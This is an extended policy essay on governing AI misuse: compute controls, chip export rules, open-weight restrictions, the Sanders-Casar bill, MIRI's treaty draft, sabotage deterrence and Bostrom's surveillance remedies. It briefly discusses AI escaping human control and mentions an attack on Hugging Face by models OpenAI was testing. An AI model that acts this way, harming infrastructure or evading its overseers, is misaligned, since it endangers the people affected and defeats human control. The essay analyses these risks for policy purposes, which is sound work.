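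He therefore supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI when it left advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. Everyone could still use the model, but for fewer things. He feared that society would instead choose identity checks and intrusive surveillance, and that people's access to AI would depend on their credentials and nationality. However, a capable group may be able to train the missing skill back in, a weakness already seen in biology.

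Buterin's latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November, answers Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open what he calls "plan C". Under this plan, safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, then use their lead to make it safer and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Buterin thinks this is effectively the same as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases a group that considers itself good speeds up to get there first. He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

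Buterin also doubts that plan C would work. If several companies adopted it, each might treat the others' progress as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He would rather spread defensive tools so widely that no organisation gains a decisive advantage. He also suggests physically dividing a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no organisation controls all of them. This would make theft and unilateral use harder, but the countries would have to cooperate each time to run the model.

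Plan C is an extreme version of defender-first access, in which the developers appoint themselves as the defenders. A short head start for hospitals and power companies is compatible with Buterin's objection, but the objection suggests that whoever grants the head start shouldn't also benefit most from extending it.

Decentralised technology isn't always defensive. Rooftop solar panels and batteries can keep a house running when the grid fails, if the system is equipped to run off-grid. But the devices that control them are often connected to the internet, and a flaw in a popular device could let an attacker switch off thousands of systems at once. It is also hard to use AI to speed up only defence, because an AI model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

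### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. In 2024, AISI announced a grants programme for research on making society safer as AI spreads, including in healthcare and energy. The programme had £8.5 million in total and offered up to £200,000 per project in its first round. These sums can pay for researchers to study how a power grid might fail, but not for new equipment.

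Private funding could be much larger. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to medical research and what it called AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. iProUP reports that Buterin has given $40 million for secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity. Both donors' money comes from technology, so they may prefer technical projects to routine needs such as staff to install updates.

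None of these sums shows whether society is getting safer. Bernardi and colleagues want governments and others to repeat a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing and carrying out a response, and measuring whether it worked. For a power grid, the last step could be an exercise in which testers try to cut off a city's electricity and engineers try to restore it.

### Who pays and who is left out

A power company has too little financial reason to buy a spare transformer. Suppose one costs $5 million and would on average save the company $1 million in lost sales and its customers $20 million in spoiled goods, lost work and medical emergencies. Buying it would produce a net benefit of $16 million, but the company would lose $4 million. A regulator can require the company to buy the spare and let it raise prices to cover the cost. Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and private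 organisations to share the cost of adaptation. AI developers could also pay through a tax or legal liability, but a government would struggle to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model weights away.

Poor countries face the same L as rich ones but a longer T, because published weights reach attackers everywhere on the same day, while a power company with old equipment and few engineers needs more time to prepare. According to EconoTimes, Buterin complains that the big AI companies' plans for sharing the benefits of AI focus on their own countries and contain no enforceable arrangements for the rest of the world. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for disease monitoring abroad, since an outbreak can reach them, but much less reason to pay for another country's power-grid transformers.

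### Whether resilience needs surveillance

Some ways of preparing society to withstand attacks require surveillance. Avoidance often requires identifying people, as when a DNA company checks its customers or the police look for hackers. Defence usually involves watching systems more than people, although software that looks for intruders in a company's network may also record what employees do. Remedy needs hardly any surveillance, because a hospital can install a generator without knowing who might attack the grid.

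A society that wanted to protect privacy could therefore spend more on remedy and on sturdier systems, but it would suffer attacks that better surveillance might have prevented. If remedy is impossible, the pressure to watch people is much greater.

### When one failure is too many

Societies normally become more resilient by learning from failures. Ukraine's power companies could study the 2015 cyberattack because they survived it. Victims survive most cyberattacks, so a society that loses power for a day can be better prepared the next time.

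Remedy could do little after an engineered pandemic that killed billions, and perhaps nobody would be left to learn from it. In the example above, losing remedy raises the remaining harm from 0.8 to 4 per cent. To get back to 0.8, avoidance and defence would each have to stop about 91 per cent instead of 80. That seems achievable, but these figures are averages, which offer little reassurance if one successful attack would end civilisation.

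Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may become permanent if society lets a problem grow even temporarily. Toner is pessimistic about a world where several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and a possible loss of control over superintelligence all arrive within a few years. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Even for misuse, she claims only that making the most of the buffer is a better bet than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

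## Restricting who can build powerful AI

A state that cannot tolerate even one successful attack may try to limit who can build dangerous AI. Most plans for this rely on compute governance, which means controlling AI development by tracking or limiting chips, data centres and large training runs. Algorithms and data are hard to control because people can copy them in seconds, but the chips that train leading models are easier to track. Only a few factories can make them, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large training run uses as much electricity as a town.

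### Where a state can intervene

There are six main places to intervene between the chip factory and the public. The United States already applies some of the controls in this table. Others are only proposals, for which the last column gives a plausible penalty.

| Control | What someone checks | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Who designed the chips and who will receive them | Chip factories, under government rules | The factory loses permission to ship chips, or its supply of machines |
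| Export controls | The buyer, its owners and the destination | Exporters and licensing officials | Prosecution of the exporter, blacklisting of the buyer |
| Register of large data centres | Location, number of chips and power use | Inspectors, with help from electricity companies | Fines, or seizure of undeclared chips |
| Customer checks | Who rents large amounts of compute | Cloud providers | The provider cuts off the customer, or loses its own access to chips |
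| Limits on training runs | How much calculation a run uses | Inspectors and monitoring devices | Shutdown of the run, prison for those responsible |
| Tests before release | What the finished model can do | A state agency or independent testers | Fines, or an order not to release the model |

AI chips are easiest to control at the factory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. US rules already make factories do some of the checking. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026), a factory anywhere in the world needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved the company that designed them. The rules are aimed mainly at China, but they also disrupt chip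 designers in Israel that the US hasn't yet approved.

Export controls and customer checks now work together. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

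A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use their chips to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a provider can't avoid it by dividing the work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

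The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), though other reports put it at about 330 advanced chips. Both figures can be right, because the limit is set in processing power and Nvidia's newer chips have more than twice as much as the H100 or H200.

Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says officials expect exporters to keep records of the data centre's own checks on those customers, including whether Chinese companies own any of them indirectly. If the data centre won't answer, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign. An exporter can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look, because Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant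 Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.

All of this does little against private malicious actors. The rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, so an American cult could rent 1,000 chips in Ohio without triggering it. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop people from getting round existing restrictions on American technology (BIS, 2026). A state could use the same records to look for dangerous projects, but a cloud provider can recognise a Chinese parent company much more easily than a malicious training run.

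Enforcement can also be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides compute to Chinese firms, in 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). It added the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, only in late 2026. If compute efficiency rises sixfold a year, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 during a two-year investigation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, former official Chris McGuire thinks the listing has essentially no effect because it omits a provision on foreign-made chips, but the article says another rule already covers them.

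Registers of data centres are less developed. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and some American senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Barnett suggests requiring that new chips work only after their location has been verified.

The United States has no limit on training runs. In the regime Barnett describes, states would forbid runs above a certain amount of computation and move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres. People could still run existing models there, so the monitors would have to tell training from ordinary use. Barnett says the methods for this still need to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. If nobody trusted the monitors, states could, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but this would also end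 the chips' legitimate use.

### Why enforcement becomes more intrusive

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a month on 100,000 chips today. The cost formula also applies to chips, so the number needed falls to 10 after ln(10,000) / ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

| Yearly factor g | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 10 chips are enough |
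|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Faster chips would shorten these times. The times would be longer if small training runs benefit less from new methods than large ones do, as some evidence suggests.

If building a powerful AI takes 100,000 chips, the builder needs a data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts. Inspectors would have to watch perhaps a few dozen sites, the companies that own them and the engineers who manage the largest training runs. An undeclared site would be hard to hide from the electricity company or from satellites. Hardly anyone outside the industry would notice the inspections.

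If building a powerful AI takes 1,000 chips, the builder needs about 125 servers, which together use roughly as much power as a large hospital. Universities, banks, film studios and small cloud companies can all have legitimate reasons to own that many. Inspectors would have to visit thousands of ordinary organisations, and cloud providers would have to ask many more customers what they were doing.

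If 10 chips were enough to build a powerful AI, the equipment would fit in a garage and use about as much electricity as charging one or two electric cars, so power use would no longer reveal the builder. The state would have to track second-hand sales of single chips, check nearly every cloud customer and be ready to search private homes. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible at some point if efficiency kept rising, for example once a single consumer graphics card was enough.

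The legal limit on training would have to fall as well. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 100,000 of them do about 10^26 in a month, so a limit just below 10^26 would stop the dangerous run. Once 10 chips are enough for such a run, the limit has to be below 10^22. That is about a thirtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the law would also restrict a lot of harmless research.

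A state could instead try to slow the rise in efficiency. If restrictions on research cut g from 6 to 2, the fall to 10 chips would take 13.3 years rather than 5.1. Barnett's regime includes such restrictions, and he suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can now advance the frontier, so the interviews might be manageable. But policing what people think about and publish is a more serious intrusion than counting machines. It would also achieve far less once AI could do the research.

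These calculations concern training. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. If its weights leak, inspectors trying to stop people from using it face the 10-chip problem immediately, whatever the value of g.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks in the paper whether governments could still halt AI if they later decided to, without arguing that they should halt it now. He describes 15 developments that might prevent a halt, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new and far more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive without human help. He classes the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and others, such as the political influence of AI companies, as reversible.

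Training a dangerous model can be irreversible even if its developer never publishes it. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett therefore wants states to prevent such models from being trained, because a promise to secure or destroy them may be impossible to verify.

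He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. He recommends that they track where chips are, keep chip production concentrated and encourage small buyers to rent compute instead of owning it. He considers the downsides relatively small. That seems right for tracking locations, but Hugging Face kept sensitive data on its own machines during an attack, and small buyers who rented their chips could no longer do that.

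People can evade all these controls by smuggling, hiding their work or moving abroad, so a realistic aim is to make unlicensed projects fewer, smaller and slower.

### Weights that are already public

Restriction works much better on a closed model than on one that people have downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how quickly the American government can act against a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreigner, inside or outside the country. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

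A letter could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published that month, because copies would have remained online. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* makes this point about published models in general. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

American rules on weights have never covered published models. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted published weights, and even closed models less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption makes sense, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

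After a model is published, a state can still forbid companies to host or use it, and can limit access to the chips needed to run thousands of copies. Neither measure stops an attacker who needs only one copy for advice. A state can do more by keeping the next model from being released, either by denying its developer chips or by forbidding publication. This may help more in computer security than in biology, because an old hacking model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, while old instructions for making a virus still work.

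### American and Chinese rules on open weights

The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. In June 2026, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July, the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not blacklisted any developer over distillation by mid-October, and describes narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. The November rule restricts the chips that Chinese companies train on but not the models they publish.

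China may restrict these models first. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed export controls on advanced AI and immediately began requiring companies to register certain exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models trained with 10^26 calculations, models with two trillion or more parameters (roughly, weights) and models that rank in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Public consultation was due to end on 15 November, and the final rules will determine how far the controls apply to publishing weights.

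If the rules do apply, they could do more to keep new models from attackers than an American ban on using those models, because they would take effect before publication. But a fixed size limit becomes less effective as models become more efficient. Z.ai designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with roughly three trillion parameters, above the limit. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Only the ranking or the amount of training could bring such a model under the rules.

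### The Sanders-Casar bill

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy these advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

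The bill defines superintelligence by what it can do. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a bill summary with a wider definition, which includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, the wider definition might already cover some of today's models.

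Inspectors can count chips before a training run starts, but they can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists. The pause would reduce this problem by stopping advanced development in general. The bill would also have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but, as Barnett argues, nobody can yet verify that every copy of a model is gone.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. President Trump opposes the idea, and told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said in that speech that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so recent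 official papers often use the term for ordinary AI.

### Proposals for mandatory tests

Federal testing before release is still voluntary. The process stems from a June 2026 executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Amodei proposes going further, with mandatory tests for both open and closed models. He supports industry plans that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, according to Anthropic.

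The largest companies disagree about how strict the law should be. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* compares two versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

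The same test has different consequences for open and closed models. If a closed model fails, its developer can add safeguards, limit who may use it and test it again. An open-weight model has to be safe even after strangers modify it, so testers need to try such modifications themselves. If it fails, there may be no safe way to publish it. Tests also come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing.

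### Does restriction bind only the law-abiding?

Opponents of restriction often argue that it binds only people who obey the law. Suppose 100 groups can build a dangerous model and one is hostile. If the 99 harmless groups obey a new law and stop while the hostile one carries on, there are as many attackers as before and fewer defenders.

This objection is strong against rules that depend on obedience, such as a ban on using a model that anyone can download, but weaker against controls on chips. If factories will not supply 100,000 chips without a licence, that stops hostile builders as well as harmless ones, as long as building a powerful AI takes that many chips. As the number needed falls towards 10, the law depends increasingly on people choosing to obey it.

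Safety rules could also protect the largest companies from competition, according to critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. Exempting smaller models would help, but a start-up would lose the exemption just as it began to catch up.

Supporters reply that delay is useful even if some people eventually get round the controls, because defenders can use the time. There is some evidence that restrictions cause delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and part of the delay to GLM-5.5 came from American companies' own defences against distillation.

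If Moonshot is right and nobody else fills the gap, attackers who rely on its models might wait up to six months longer for a new capability. Together with the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI estimates, that would give defenders as much as 10 to 13 months. That might be long enough to phase in the American rule on DNA orders, but not to replace a large power transformer.

The restrictions may also become less effective over time, because they give Chinese developers a reason to stop depending on American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but that China's AI industry could eventually become less vulnerable to outside restrictions. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding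 out whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

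## Global agreements and world government

A country can restrict its own AI builders, but attackers can still use AI from abroad against it. One permissive country is enough to supply attackers everywhere, because it can let companies publish the weights of dangerous models, let them rent chips to foreigners, or let a hostile group train its own model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

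As AI gets cheaper, more countries could host a dangerous project. Suppose each of them has a 95 per cent chance of enforcing limits on such a project, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 77 per cent with five countries, 21 per cent with 30, and practically zero with 190. In practice, governments put pressure on one another, which can improve these odds. The main proposals for global control differ in how much pressure they would apply.

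The table lists five proposals, starting with the one that requires the least authority over states. The last column covers the case where ten chips are enough to train a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who must join | How others detect cheating | What happens to a state that refuses | Does it work once ten chips are enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal among chip suppliers | The few states that make advanced chips and the machines for making them | Sales records and checks on buyers | It gets no new chips | No, too many chips are already in private hands |
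| Threats of sabotage, plus joint controls against terrorists | The United States and China, then other powers | Mostly spying | Rivals may hack or bomb its project | Hardly, because small groups offer no obvious target |
| Treaty with limits and inspections | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Inspections, spying and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or air strikes | No, so the treaty must stop research from getting that far |
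| Single international project | Every state that could build a rival | The same methods as under a treaty | It loses its share of the benefits and may face the same penalties | Only if the project's own AI can protect everyone |
| Preventive policing under global governance | Every state | Surveillance of everyone | Other states force it to comply | Possibly, if the surveillance is almost perfect |

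### A deal among the chip suppliers

Making the most advanced AI chips requires American designs, Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. The governments of these countries could agree to allow sales only to countries that inspect their own data centres. A permissive country would then have a reason to enforce the limits even if it had never signed an agreement. Rules against money laundering already spread in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members, sets the rules, and many other countries follow them because banks are wary of any country on its blacklist.

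In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chip-making machines to China, so part of such a deal exists. But the restrictions target a rival state, and China has responded by trying to make everything itself. If China becomes a large exporter of AI chips, the deal will work only if China joins.

A supply deal also does nothing about chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A builder who needs 1,000 chips could still use 1,000 unmonitored ones, even if ten million others were under inspection.

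### Threatening to sabotage rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can restrain one another without a treaty. Suppose China learns that the United States is close to an AI that would let it dominate the world. China has good reason to sabotage the project, because it would be at the Americans' mercy if they kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if they lost control. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. If both governments know this, neither has much to gain by trying to build such an AI. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

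A saboteur could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can't easily protect itself, because missiles can destroy any data centre above ground and an underground one takes three to five times as long to build. They want states to make the standoff safer by explaining in advance what they would do at each stage, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and reveal only whether a site was following the rules.

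One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a slightly better chatbot or a superintelligence. A state could therefore wait too long for certainty, or act without it and start a war over a system that isn't a superintelligence. Inspections would help, but they would also make the arrangement more like a treaty.

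Terrorists are harder to deter, since they may welcome their own destruction and may have no data centre to bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add joint efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips, help companies guard their weights, and push them to detect malicious users. This part of the plan requires little trust between China and the United States, because a pandemic started by terrorists would hurt both. But each country would have to reveal some information. A shared register of chips would help catch smugglers, but it would also show each country which of the other's sites to attack.

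### A treaty with limits and inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt to AI development because nobody could verify it and no threat of force would back it. Later in 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that provides for both verification and force. It explains how states would check on one another in more detail than an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Barnett, who also helped draft the 2025 treaty, describes a regime based on it. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that superintelligence would escape human control, but they note that a halt would also prevent its misuse.

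The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 calculations | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training run below 10^22 | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

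Under these limits, nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b again, because each took four or five times as much computation as the highest limit allows. But people could keep and use the copies they have already downloaded.

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. That makes secret violations on a single cluster impractical, at least initially. But if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then after four years the same cluster could match today's 10^24 run in about three weeks. If it falls sixfold each year, this would be possible after about two and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part but see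 no alternative.

The same cluster can do 10^22 calculations in 18 days without anyone's approval. That is a lot of computation for removing a downloaded model's refusals or teaching it about viruses. The treaty would limit how capable an attacker's model could become, but attackers would still have the models that exist when it takes effect.

#### Catching and punishing cheats

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Both countries would use satellites and spies as well as the data-centre monitoring and researcher interviews that Barnett describes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, although millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

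If a country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. It would be difficult to hide a hall full of chips in that time, but easy to copy a model's weights. The council must also approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious weakness because China could block inspections in China and the United States could block them at home. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested none in its first 25 years.

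Punishment would normally begin with trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could hack or bomb a project anywhere, including in a country that had never joined the treaty, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

So this treaty also ultimately relies on sabotage, though everyone would at least know beforehand what would provoke an attack. It is hard to believe anyone would bomb a data centre in Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. They admit that neither government yet wants such a treaty, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

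### One project for the whole world

States could also build advanced AI together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European laboratory where many countries study particle physics. If the aim is to keep AI from attackers, the project would have to keep its weights secret and would need a ban on rivals. The comparison with CERN is then misleading, because CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and nothing stops anyone else from building a particle accelerator.

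The ban would need much the same chip tracking and inspections as MIRI's treaty. The project adds a reason to join, because members would share the benefits of an AI that none of them could lawfully build alone. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a purely national project. An official commission that advises the US Congress on China has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would sabotage such a project rather than wait to see how the US used the result.

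A joint project would give China less reason for sabotage, but its members would still have to decide who could give the AI orders. If each member had a veto, they might agree on very little. Without vetoes, whoever controlled the project could end up controlling the world. A single theft could also undo the arrangement, because the thief would have the most capable model in existence.

### Bostrom's two remedies

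Bostrom proposes the most far-reaching response to the vulnerable world. He considers a general halt to technological development hopeless, and doubts that human nature could be changed enough that nobody would want mass destruction. This leaves preventive policing and effective global governance as general remedies. Preventive policing would let each state stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack. Global governance would make states cooperate when civilisation depended on it, even if they had strong reasons to refuse.

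Policing is the main defence against private attacks. Global governance matters because even one state that failed to police its people could give an attacker a place to prepare a pandemic. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to do this policing to one that shelters pirates, even if it refuses only because its constitution protects privacy.

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an official looks at the pictures and can speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year.

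The harder problem is accuracy. If one person in a million would help destroy civilisation, as Bostrom guesses, and a tenth of them act each year, as before, there would be 800 plotters a year. A system that wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000 each year would accuse eight million, or 10,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter. Even then, the system could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 100,000 each year. It would also have to miss almost nobody, since even if it caught 99.9 per cent of plotters, about four would escape every five years.

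Bostrom argues that the case for these remedies is stronger the more likely it is that the world is vulnerable, but he doesn't claim that it outweighs the objections. He warns that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He also worries that a dangerous discovery could spread in days, while a surveillance system takes years to build. One option is to build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he grants that this too makes oppression more likely.

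In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, people could accept the drawbacks of these remedies and get little protection.

#### Would this be a singleton?

A world authority that could force any state to police its people would come close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an authority that nobody can challenge. Bostrom requires only that it reliably solve the few problems that could ruin civilisation, so countries could keep their own taxes, schools and courts. He adds that, in theory, one superpower could fill this role if it were strong enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. It might be difficult to keep such an authority to its narrow task, since nobody could overrule it.

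### What nuclear controls achieved

Advocates of global AI agreements often point to nuclear weapons, but the boldest plan to control those weapons failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

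The failure of the Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for a single AI project. Even less than a year after Hiroshima, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let the other keep an advantage while the controls were being set up. The country leading in AI would face the same question of when to give up its lead.

Less ambitious controls did better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids other members to acquire them. It has 191 parties, according to Scher and colleagues. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is not the only reason, because many countries also felt safe under American or Soviet protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and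 continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited a site in Iraq without discovering that it housed part of a secret weapons programme, because they looked only at what Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider powers to search for undeclared material. It did better in North Korea, where in 1992 it noticed discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea then refused a special inspection, and the IAEA had no power to force a government to end a violation.

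For malicious use, the most relevant fact is that no private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb. That success required neither a world government nor complete obedience from states, but it owed a great deal to the properties of uranium:

- **Quantity.** A simple bomb needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and clever programming doesn't change that. The number of chips needed for a given AI keeps falling.
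- **Counting.** If someone steals uranium, there is less of it in the store. If someone copies a model's weights, the originals are still there and nothing is missing.
- **Purpose.** Few businesses have any use for highly enriched uranium. Millions want AI chips, so inspectors must find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

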